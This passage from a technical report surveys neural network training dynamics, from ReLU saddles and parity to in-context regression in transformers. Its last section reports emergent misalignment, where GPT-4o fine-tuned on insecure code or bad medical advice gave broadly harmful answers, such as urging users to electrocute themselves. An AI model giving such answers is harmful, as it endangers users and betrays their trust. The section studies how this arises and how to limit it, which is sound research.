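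When the student and teacher networks each have only two units, the difficulty is temporary. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* shows that, from very small initial weights, both student units first turn towards the direction halfway between the teacher's vectors. They approach a saddle there and later separate. If the teacher's vectors are at right angles, the loss at this saddle is 0.089, compared with 0.34 for the best constant prediction.

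An apparent local minimum in an experiment may not be one. If the output weights are trainable, two units with nearly equal input weights and large, opposite output weights can compute

[σ((w + δu)·x) − σ((w − δu)·x)] / 2δ

which approaches (u·x)σ′(w·x) as δ shrinks. The loss can keep falling slowly as δ goes to zero and the output weights go to infinity. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes such channels. They become steeper across as they go on, so training stalls at the edge of stability and appears to have reached a flat minimum. This cannot be what happened to Safran and Shamir's students, whose output weights were fixed at 1.

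ReLU units can also get stuck off. If every unit is off for some training example, that example contributes nothing to the gradient. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) uses this to construct bad local minima for every dataset whose two classes can be separated by a plane, even though a one-layer model can easily learn to separate them. For one such task, it proves that a small enough network very probably ends at a bad local minimum, while a large enough one very probably reaches a global minimum.

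### Perfect training accuracy and poor predictions

Gradient descent can reach a global minimum of the training loss and still generalise poorly. In matrix completion, the starting weights determined which zero-loss solution training found. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) demonstrated the same effect in standard image classifiers.

The network first memorised several copies of each training image, each with a random label and some pixels blanked out. It was then trained on the original images with the true labels. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet18, a residual network, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was above 99.99% in every case.

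| Training on the true labels | From random weights | From memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation (random crops and flips) | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Across four architectures and four datasets, test accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points under plain training, with the largest drop on CIFAR-100. The drop was larger when more randomly labelled copies were made of each image.

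Plain training left the network close to its bad start. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the initial and final weights, divided by the length of the final weights. Starting from random weights, the ResNet18 moved 0.95 to fit the true labels. Starting from the memorised weights, it moved only 0.21, just enough to correct its answers on the training images. With all three additions it moved 12.4, although part of this increase arises because the penalty shrinks the final weights and so makes the divisor smaller.

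Liu and colleagues conclude that the implicit bias of stochastic gradient descent is too weak to undo a bad start, and that explicit regularisation, including penalties and data augmentation, matters more than researchers had thought. Their table complicates the second conclusion because momentum, which adds no penalty, recovered nearly all the lost accuracy by itself. At the momentum value they used, steps in a constant direction can grow to ten times their usual length, so larger steps may partly explain the recovery. They used only standard learning rates and note that unusually large ones might also escape the bad start.

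### Parity

In the parity task, each input is a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah chose the subset at random and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 10d hidden units, which is wide enough to represent every parity function. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing.

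The task is hard partly because a nearly correct guess at the subset does no better than chance. Any two different parity functions h and h′ agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that gets one bit of the subset wrong is right 50% of the time, the same as a guess that gets every bit wrong. The two functions are therefore uncorrelated, meaning that the average of h(x)h′(x) over all inputs is zero.

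This makes the gradient almost useless. Let p(x) be the network's output and g(x) its slope with respect to one particular weight. With the squared loss, the slope of the loss for that weight is

average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x)

The first term does not depend on the target h, so everything the gradient reveals about the target is in the second. There are 2^d possible targets, and they are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1. The squares of the second term, added up over all the targets, therefore cannot exceed the average of g(x)². (This is Bessel's inequality, a version of Pythagoras' theorem: the squared components of a vector along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length.) Dividing by the number of targets and adding up over all the weights gives

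variance of the gradient over targets ≤ G²/2^d

where G² is the average squared length of the gradient of p.

For d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/32,768. Detecting a signal this small amid the random variation between examples takes on the order of a billion examples per step, and that number doubles with each extra bit. The bound holds for all weights and architectures, so a wider or deeper network does not help unless G also becomes enormous. The bound does not depend on whether the loss has bad local minima or saddles, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report that the failures in their experiments did not seem to come from such points.

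The training data contain enough information to find the unknown subset. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the standard solution, in which each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, for the subset, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations once there are slightly more than d of them. Elimination needs the equations to be exact, so it breaks down if some labels are wrong, and the fastest known algorithm for that case takes less than exponential time but far more than polynomial time. The gradient of the full loss averages over examples, which hides the exact equations that elimination needs.

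### Does the argument cover real training?

The variance bound concerns the exact gradient at a fixed setting of the weights. To turn it into a theorem about training, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have to assume that the learner receives each gradient with a tiny, arbitrary error. Stochastic gradient descent instead uses gradients computed on individual examples, and these gradients contain the input and the label. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the target from such gradients, so the bound does not prove that stochastic gradient descent cannot learn parity. Researchers have designed a contrived network that learns parity by stochastic gradient descent.

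Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved a lower bound for ordinary stochastic gradient descent with no added error. The target functions, sin(u·x) for an unknown vector u of length √d, are continuous relatives of parity. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is the correlation loss, which is the negative of the product of the network's output and the desired output.

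With one hidden unit, each step adds a multiple of the current input to the weights. If the multiples contain almost no information about u, the weights follow a random walk, and a random direction in d dimensions has a cosine of only about 1/√d with u. The hard part of the proof is showing that this holds even though the multiples depend on the data and on earlier steps. For two-layer networks with a learning rate of at most 1/d, the loss stays almost exactly at its initial value for e^(d^(1/3)) steps, even if the hidden units are sine functions. The guarantee covers only about 22,000 steps for d = 1,000 but more than 10⁴³ for d = 1,000,000, so the result is mainly about how the difficulty grows with d.

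### Three hidden bits among fifty

If the hidden subset is small, there are far fewer possible targets. Fifty bits have 2⁵⁰ subsets, about 10¹⁵, but only 19,600 contain exactly three bits. By the same variance bound, the informative part of the gradient can be as large as G/140. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that networks learn such sparse parities. They tried two-layer ReLU networks, Transformers, single units with a sine function and several other designs on problems with up to 30 bits and two to four hidden ones. Every design reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs at some learning rate, although a few needed batches of 16 or more. On the 50-bit problem, the loss typically stayed flat for a long time, then dropped suddenly.

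Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the flat stretch is blind search that eventually gets lucky, although it looks that way. Blind search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times to succeed, even with different training examples. Widening the network, which would give a blind search more guesses in parallel, stopped speeding up training beyond a certain width.

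Their alternative explanation starts from the gradient at the first step. Suppose that two bits are hidden among 51, and take a single ReLU unit with all weights equal to 1 and the correlation loss. Apart from its sign, the slope for each weight is the average of label × bit over all inputs, with the product counted as zero unless the input has more +1s than −1s.

- For a hidden bit, label × bit equals the other hidden bit, because a bit times itself is 1. The average is 0.056, since each bit is slightly more likely to be +1 when the majority are.
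- For any other bit, label × bit is a product of three different bits, and the average has size 0.0011.

With two hidden bits, the slopes for those bits are 49 times as large as the rest. With four, the slopes are 0.0011 for the hidden bits and 0.00007 for the rest, a gap about 50 times smaller. Detecting the gap takes roughly 300 examples with two hidden bits and 800,000 with four. Barak and colleagues show that the number of examples grows like n^(k−1) for k hidden bits among n.

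"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" proves that a two-layer ReLU network learns sparse parity, the parity of k hidden bits among n input bits. The theorem assumes that k is even, that the starting weights are specially chosen as ±1, and that each batch has about n^k examples. It does not cover ordinary random starting weights or batches of one example, but both worked in the paper's experiments.

A simplified network shows why the loss stays flat in the meantime. Its input is 300 bits, split into three groups of 100 with one hidden bit in each, and its output is the product of three weighted sums, one per group. All weights start at 1, and the network is trained on the correlation loss. Under gradient flow, the weight z of each hidden bit follows dz/dt = z², while all other weights stay constant. The three-factor equation from the section on multiplying numbers takes this same form near the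 origin. Starting from z = 1, the solution is z = 1/(1 − t).

| Time | Weight z of each hidden bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |

The weight grows throughout, but the other 99 bits in each group hide its effect until it reaches about 10, roughly the size of their combined random sum. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose steadily while the loss was flat, and it distinguished these runs from runs on pure noise.

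Sparse parity also requires feature learning. Barak and colleagues show that no moderately sized set of fixed features can fit all the sparse parities, which rules out narrow networks in the lazy regime. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that, at the start of training, if too few hidden units differ from one another, different parity targets produce the same all-zero gradients, and the learners it analyses cannot make progress on any of them. A network of width proportional to k can represent the target once the hidden bits are known, so the extra width is needed only to find them.

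Learning a parity of k hidden bits among d becomes difficult again as k grows. With ten hidden bits among fifty, there are about ten billion candidate sets. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), researchers conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need about d^(k−1) steps, with one example per step, to learn such a parity. A larger model can often learn it from fewer examples.

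### Which targets are learnable?

Parity is an extreme case of a broader class, in which the target depends on the input only through a few hidden directions. A target with one hidden direction is called a single-index model and has the form φ(u·x), where u is a unit vector and φ is some function. A target with several is called a multi-index model, and the ReLU teachers above are examples. Most of the theory assumes Gaussian inputs, so the inputs alone provide no information about the hidden directions.

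The difficulty of learning such a target depends on φ. Under a Gaussian distribution, the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are uncorrelated with one another. The information exponent s of φ is the degree of the lowest-degree Hermite polynomial that correlates with φ. It is 1 for the ReLU function, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. If a hidden unit's direction has a small cosine ρ with u, the slope towards u is proportional to ρ^(s−1). A random start has ρ of about 1/√d, so detecting the slope takes about d^(s−1) examples. For d = 1,000, that is a thousand examples when s = 2, a million when s = 3 and a billion when s = 4.

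Barzilai and Shamir proved that stochastic gradient descent, using each example once with the correlation loss, needs at least about this many examples (and at least about d when s = 1). Their theorem covers two-layer networks, and also deeper ones if rare large values do not dominate the gradients. Products of several factors, such as parity, are especially hard. If φ is a product of p smooth, bounded functions with mean zero, each depending on a different direction and all the directions perpendicular, the information exponent is p.

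Transforming the labels avoids much of this difficulty. For the target y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is zero, so the labels have no linear relationship with the hidden direction. The average of y³z is 324, so the cubes of the labels do. The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that this exponent is 2 for every even polynomial and 1 for every other polynomial. Training repeatedly on the same examples can have a similar effect without an explicit transformation.

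*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) reports that single-index targets with a generative exponent above 2 are finely tuned constructions, and that small changes to them remove the difficulty. An efficient algorithm can learn the other single-index targets from a number of examples proportional to d. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives a gradient-based method for two-layer networks that nearly matches the known lower bounds. If only m of the d entries of u are non-zero, the method needs fewer examples. For d = 10,000, m = 10 and a generative exponent of 2, it needs on the order of m² = 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

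*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer network can learn a broad class of polynomial targets with several hidden directions from about d examples in about d² time, where d is the input dimension. No method could learn them from substantially fewer examples. Gradient descent first trains the hidden layer alone, and then the output weights. Early in training, each hidden unit grows fastest along the strongest hidden direction, much as a deep linear network learns its strongest component first. If the first stage is too short, noise from the limited data remains. If it is too long, all the units line up with the strongest direction and the network misses the others. The proof therefore stops the first stage at an intermediate time.

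The theorem assumes that the number of hidden directions and the degree of the polynomial stay fixed as d grows, that the inputs are Gaussian, and that every hidden direction shows up in the second-order statistics of the data, weighted by the slope of the loss. It excludes targets in which some directions become detectable only after the network has learned others. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) shows that two-layer networks can learn targets whose hidden directions contribute unequally, and can do so at the best possible rates, again mainly when a second-order signal is present.

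These assumptions about the data matter as much as the target. Suppose each bit in the parity task is +1 three quarters of the time instead of half. If there are three hidden bits, each then has a covariance of 0.19 with the label and every other bit has a covariance of zero, so a simple linear method can find the hidden bits. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that neural networks learn parity efficiently when the inputs have helpful structure. Photographs and text are far from Gaussian, and Simon and colleagues write that real data distributions do not yet have a simple characterisation. So no one can compute an information exponent for recognising a cat, or check in advance whether such a task meets the conditions of these theorems.

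## Transformers that solve regression problems given in their input

In the earlier sections, each network learned one function during training and stored it in its weights. A transformer can also learn a new function at inference, when its weights are fixed. If its input contains a few examples of a task, it can often do the task on a new case. Researchers call this in-context learning and often study it with linear regression, because they can analyse both how the transformer trains and what method it uses once trained.

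Each training sequence consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a final input x whose y is missing. All the pairs in a sequence follow the same linear rule, y = w·x, but w changes from sequence to sequence. The training loss is the squared error in predicting the missing y. No fixed function from x to y can make this loss small, so the transformer has to infer the rule from the pairs.

### Gradient descent inside a layer

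A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors called tokens. An attention layer multiplies each token by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then adds to each token j the sum

Σᵢ (keyᵢ · queryⱼ) valueᵢ

so token i affects token j more if its key matches token j's query. A standard layer first converts these matching scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Linear attention uses the raw scores.

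von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one linear attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. Let the example tokens be (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the last token (x, 0). Choose the weight matrices so that each token's key and query are its x, and its value is η times its y. The layer then adds this sum to the 0 in the last token:

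η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Gradient descent can fit the model ŷ = w·x to the same pairs by minimising the loss ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². At w = 0 the gradient is −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for x is then w·x = η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which is the same sum.

Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with η = 0.2. Gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 6 for x = 3. The attention layer computes the scores 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6 and the values 0.4 and 0.8, and adds 3 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.8 = 6. (von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the pairs, so in their notation this learning rate is 0.4.)

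This computation is separate from the training of the transformer, although both are gradient descent.

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The transformer's weight matrices | The tokens of one sequence |
| Loss | Error on the missing y, over many sequences | Error on the example pairs in one sequence |
| Learning rate | Chosen by the experimenter | Stored in the weight matrices |

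The layer never stores w = 2. If the next sequence contains (1, 5) and (2, 10), the same matrices give 15 for x = 3.

More layers can carry out more steps of gradient descent if each layer also updates the example tokens and subtracts its sum instead of adding it. Only the example tokens supply keys and values. With η = 0.1, one step gives w = 1. The layer replaces the targets 2 and 4 with the remaining errors 1 and 2, and leaves −3 in the last token. A second identical layer brings w to 1.5 and the last token to −4.5, and a final change of sign gives the prediction 4.5. In this example, each further layer halves the remaining error.

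### What training finds

Suitable weights can exist without training finding them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on sequences of ten pairs with ten-dimensional inputs, drawing new rules at every training step. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate. Its weights matched the constructed weights, apart from a rescaling that does not affect the output. Mixtures of the trained and constructed weights also had the same loss.

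*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that every global minimum of the training loss for such a layer implements one step of gradient descent. Training could still end elsewhere because the loss is non-convex. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from a suitable random start, for a loss averaged over infinitely many sequences with Gaussian inputs and Gaussian rules.

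For one-dimensional inputs with variance 1, this is a problem from earlier in the report. Let a be the weight that produces the value and b the product of the weights that produce the key and query. Apart from a constant, the loss is

½Γ(ab − 1/Γ)², where Γ = 1 + 2/N

This is the two-number problem with target 1/Γ. The theorem assumes that a and b start equal and positive, so the flow starts on the line that leads away from the saddle. It also assumes that their starting product is less than twice the target. With more input dimensions, b becomes a matrix, and the proof uses the same two tools as for deep linear networks, balanced weights and a PL inequality.

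The trained layer's prediction is

ŷ = x · Γ⁻¹ × (average of yᵢxᵢ over the pairs)

where in general Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N) I. Here Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and tr Λ is the sum of its diagonal entries. The matrix Γ⁻¹ replaces the single learning rate and allows different step sizes in different directions. Plain gradient descent would need several steps if the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others.

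The formula is slightly wrong even for very long test sequences. In one dimension with N = 20 training pairs, Γ is 1.1, so the prediction is about 9% too small. The smaller step is the best compromise for sequences of 20 pairs because the average of xᵢ² varies by chance in them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the squared error has one part that shrinks like 1/M, where M is the number of pairs in the test sequence, and another that shrinks like 1/N², which longer test sequences do not reduce.

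### Inputs on a different scale

The formula also predicts how the layer behaves outside its training distribution. The layer works for any w, including values much larger than those in training. If the labels are noisy or depend on x nonlinearly, the layer approximates the best linear fit, provided both the training and test sequences are long. Changing only the final input does little harm if the test sequence is long.

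Multiplying every input by c, however, multiplies the average of yᵢxᵢ by c² and makes the layer's predictions too large by that factor. If the earlier example keeps the rule y = 2x but uses the inputs 2 and 4, the pairs are (2, 4) and (4, 8). With η = 0.2, the layer's sum corresponds to w = 0.2 × (8 + 32) = 8, and the prediction for x = 3 is 24 instead of 6. Ordinary least squares divides by the sum of xᵢ² in the sequence and predicts 6 for both sets of inputs. The layer and least squares agree closely on the training distribution but differ elsewhere.

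Training on inputs of varying scale does not fix the layer. Zhang and colleagues drew a new variance for each input coordinate in every sequence, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Gradient flow again reached a global minimum, but for long sequences the average prediction was a third of the correct value. The layer has one fixed step size per coordinate, and the step size that minimises the average loss is correct only when the variance is 3. The error therefore comes from the limits of what a single linear layer can represent, not from optimisation.

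Zhang and colleagues got better results with larger transformers, which used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 20-dimensional regression. Models trained on inputs of fixed variance still worked when the variance changed moderately, but failed when it was four or nine times as large. Training on inputs of varying variance helped, though at nine times the variance these models still did worse than least squares. Errors also rose sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the vectors marking each token's position are the cause, because training never updates the ones for later positions.

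These models are far simpler than language models. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the construction's assumptions fail in practical transformers and that the construction does not explain their in-context learning. Von Oswald and colleagues also expect their results to explain only part of the process, but they describe their trained transformers as "mesa-optimizers", a term from AI safety research for a trained network that itself runs an optimisation.

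### A limited set of training rules

The convergence theorem assumes an endless supply of rules. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead fixed a set of M random rules and drew every training sequence from one of them. The pairs were new each time and the labels contained noise of variance σ². They compared the trained transformers with two ideal methods:

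- Ridge regression chooses the w that minimises Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + σ²‖w‖². It is the best possible method when the rules come from a standard Gaussian distribution, and it doesn't use the training set of rules.
- The memorising method takes a weighted average of the M training rules. The weight of rule w is proportional to exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²/2σ²), so rules that fit the pairs well dominate. It is the best possible method for sequences from the training rules.

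Suppose σ² = 0.25 and the training rules are w = 1 and w = 2.5. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit w = 2 exactly, which gives 6 at x = 3. Ridge regression estimates w as 10/5.25 ≈ 1.90 and predicts 5.7, while the memorising method gives almost all the weight to 2.5 and predicts 7.5. If the pairs are instead (1, 2.5) and (2, 5), which fit the training rule w = 2.5, the memorising method correctly predicts 7.5 and ridge regression predicts 7.1.

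The memorising method has a lower training loss than ridge regression for any finite number of training rules M, so a perfect optimiser would always find it. In experiments with eight-dimensional inputs and up to 16 pairs, transformers trained on up to about 64 rules behaved like the memorising method. With more rules, they moved away from it and did much better on new rules. Training on more sequences per rule brought the model closer to the memorising method when M was small, but closer to ridge regression, despite its higher training loss, once M passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768.

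The number of rules also affected how the predictions changed during training. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. Below it, the predictions first approached those of ridge regression and then moved away. The time of closest approach grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of rules, so doubling M delayed it by about 40%. Above the threshold, the predictions kept approaching those of ridge regression, even when Raventós and colleagues trained the model for four times as long.

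Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed this reversal in detail. They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights on between 1 and 32,768 rules. With 16 to 128 rules, the loss on new rules fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorising method. Models trained on 182 and 256 rules ended in between. With 362 or more, the model reached ridge regression and stayed there. This threshold for keeping ridge regression is far lower than the one Raventós and colleagues found, but they also found that the threshold depends on the model and the training method. In their small transformer, greater capacity raised it and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it.

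A model that stops using the general method may still have it in its weights. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports the same reversal in a transformer with three blocks. In its experiments, projecting the weights after training, according to how strongly each direction affects the output, recovered at least some of the lost performance on new rules. The memorised information appeared to lie in the directions with little effect.

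Memorising is useful for training because it needs less evidence. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares ideal predictors on a similar task with 128 hidden sources. A predictor that knows the sources nearly reaches its best performance after about 100 symbols, while a general one needs about 10,000 to perform comparably.

### Loss against complexity

These experiments leave open why training finds the general method at all if a better fit exists, and why further training loses it. Carroll and colleagues propose an answer from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of Bayesian inference.

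Bayesian inference gives every setting of the weights a probability instead of following a path through them. After n examples, that probability is proportional to the prior times e^(−nL), where L is the average loss. The loss must be a negative log-likelihood, which for Gaussian noise is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The probability of a solution is the total over all the settings near it, so a solution can gain probability from a low loss or from having many neighbours that are nearly as good.

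Watanabe's formula combines the two effects. The negative logarithm of the total, called the free energy, is approximately

nL + λ ln n

and the solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The number λ is the learning coefficient. The volume of nearby weights with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero. For one weight w with loss w², that region is 0.02 wide at ε = 0.0001, and λ is ½. With loss w⁴ it is 0.2 wide, and λ is ¼.

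If the loss curves upwards in every direction, each weight contributes ½ to λ, so a model with d weights has λ = d/2. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ is smaller than this when the best solutions form a curve or surface, as they usually do in neural networks. In the two-number problem, the loss rises only in the direction across the curve ab = 1, so λ is ½ although there are two weights. λ therefore acts as half the number of weights that matter.

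Suppose that a simple solution has a loss higher by 0.01 per example than a complex one, but a λ lower by 5. Its free energy is lower as long as

0.01n < 5 ln n

which holds up to about 4,170 examples. If the smaller terms in the formula cancel, the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 4,000 examples and 1,700 to 1 against it at 5,000. Reducing the loss gap to 0.001 moves the crossover to about 54,500 examples. If the two losses are equal, the solution with the lower λ wins at every large n, as *Patterning* (2026) notes.

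Carroll and colleagues apply this to the transformers, with ridge regression as the simple solution. When there are few rules, memorising them has both a lower loss and a lower λ, so training should move directly to memorising. As the number of rules grows, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks. Training should then favour ridge regression at first and switch to memorising later, and the switch should come later when there are more rules.

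To test this, they estimated λ for the fully trained transformers. They let the weights wander randomly near their trained values and measured the average rise in the loss, which is larger when λ is larger. The estimates for memorising transformers increased with the number of rules and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the reversal first appeared. Above 32 rules the estimates unexpectedly stopped rising, which may mean that these transformers memorise only part of what the ideal method uses.

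### Does the formula apply to gradient descent?

Applying Watanabe's result here is a hypothesis, because the result is about Bayesian inference, while gradient descent follows a single path and does not assign probabilities to solutions. Carroll and colleagues treat the number of training steps as if it were n and predict the order of events but not their timing. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that experiments have confirmed the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but describes its link to stages in ordinary training as a conjecture. *Math for AI safety* calls this a central open question. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies gradient descent with added noise and also leaves open whether the theory explains ordinary training.

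Memorising has a lower loss than ridge regression for any finite number of rules, so the Bayesian theory predicts that a transformer will always switch to memorising after enough examples. In the experiments, the transformers trained on 362 or more rules never switched. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including too few weights, too little training, a loss of the ability to adapt late in training, and a difference between Bayesian inference and gradient descent, but they could not decide between these explanations.

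The two main terms of the formula also do not explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later switches to a simpler general solution with the same loss. Increasing n favours lower loss, not lower complexity, so explaining this switch would require the smaller terms. Despite these gaps, *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the regression experiments to help argue for studying how training data shape models.

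*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also explains the reversal as a trade-off between loss and complexity, but it measures complexity by how far a computer can compress each method's code and data. It models the transformer's output as a mixture of the memorising and general methods' predictions, and the trade-off determines the share of each. Three fitted numbers per setting were enough to predict the outputs of transformers across 11 training runs, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression (1 would be a perfect match). Wider transformers behaved as if complexity were penalised less, and they memorised more.

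Wurgaft and colleagues' model predicts that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of rules, and may become practically infinite. In experiments where transformers predicted the colours of balls drawn from urns, even those trained on many urns drifted slowly towards memorising. They therefore dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that models above the threshold only move closer to the general method. Training for four times as long, as Raventós and colleagues did, could miss such a slow drift. However, the model describes the outputs it was fitted to and does not derive the trade-off from the optimiser.

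Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, doubt that two separate solutions compete. They expand the memorising method into polynomial terms in the input numbers. The degree-one term predicts from the average training rule. The main degree-three term is close to (Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ) · x, the sum that the single attention layer computes, and it approximates ridge regression when there are many pairs. Higher terms depend on finer statistics of the training rules and pull predictions towards those rules.

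Kernel methods, which fit a linear model on fixed features, learn the low-degree terms first. On this account, the general method is an unfinished version of the memorising one, and a model generalises because it has not yet fully fitted its training distribution. A linear attention layer cannot represent the higher-degree terms, so it cannot show the reversal, though it can still overfit in a weaker sense. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that a single such layer does much better on its training examples than on new ones when there are few training examples, and that the gap shrinks sharply as their number grows.

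Turnbull and Simon observed the predicted order in lazy networks, whose features do not change. The error on new rules fell as the network learned the degree-three term, then began to rise after about ten million examples. They also trained a lazy network on only four rules in three dimensions, chosen to average zero and have equal variance in every direction. It learned to handle new rules and showed no sign of memorising after a billion examples.

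They then trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 rules that differed mainly in their fourth-order statistics, which describe how far a distribution's tails depart from a Gaussian's. Shrinking these statistics to 30% of their usual size delayed memorising, and removing them kept the transformer close to ridge regression throughout training. Every set had the same number of rules, so that number alone cannot determine when memorising begins. The theory assumes linear rules and Gaussian inputs, and Turnbull and Simon leave extending it to natural language for future work.

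## Language models that fit the same fine-tuning data and behave differently

In the regression experiments, memorising the training rules and solving each problem afresh both gave a low loss on the same data, and researchers could write down both methods in advance. Nobody can list in advance the methods a large language model might learn. In the two cases below, training succeeded as measured by the loss, and experimenters found the unexpected behaviour only by asking questions unrelated to the training data.

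Both cases involve fine-tuning, in which developers take a model already trained on huge amounts of text and on examples of helpful conversation, and continue training it on a smaller, specialised dataset. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for a language model is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each next word of the desired answer.

### Narrow training data, harmful answers everywhere

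In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code that the user had not asked for. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity.

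*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code requested for teaching purposes, did not show the effect. The code in the teaching control was nearly the same as the original insecure code, so learning to write insecure code cannot by itself have made the model harmful elsewhere.

Most studies measure emergent misalignment as Betley and co-authors did. They ask the fine-tuned model a few open-ended questions, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. By this measure, researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with bad advice in many fields, with rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and even with examples that expressed unpopular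 aesthetic tastes.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why training finds a general solution, which makes the model harmful everywhere, when the data require only a narrow one. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, they report that experts failed to predict this result in a pre-registered survey, whose design the researchers fixed before collecting any answers.

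### Teaching a model only the narrow task

Researchers had GPT-4o write questions on subjects such as medicine, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, and then fine-tuned models on the wrong answers. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

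Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce models that gave bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned. Models still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. With one bad example to twelve good ones, the general misalignment vanished, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was a penalty on changed behaviour elsewhere. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

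KL(p, q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over the possible next words. Suppose the original model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37. If the probabilities have not changed, it is zero. The team added this quantity, computed on questions about other subjects, to the ordinary loss on the bad medical advice. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

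A model trained with a weak penalty could also score 0% on the general questions, but scaling up its weight changes by a constant factor made it generally misaligned. It had learned the general solution, but just too weakly to affect its answers. The comparison below uses models trained with a stronger penalty, because scaling did not make them generally misaligned.

### Comparing the narrow and general solutions

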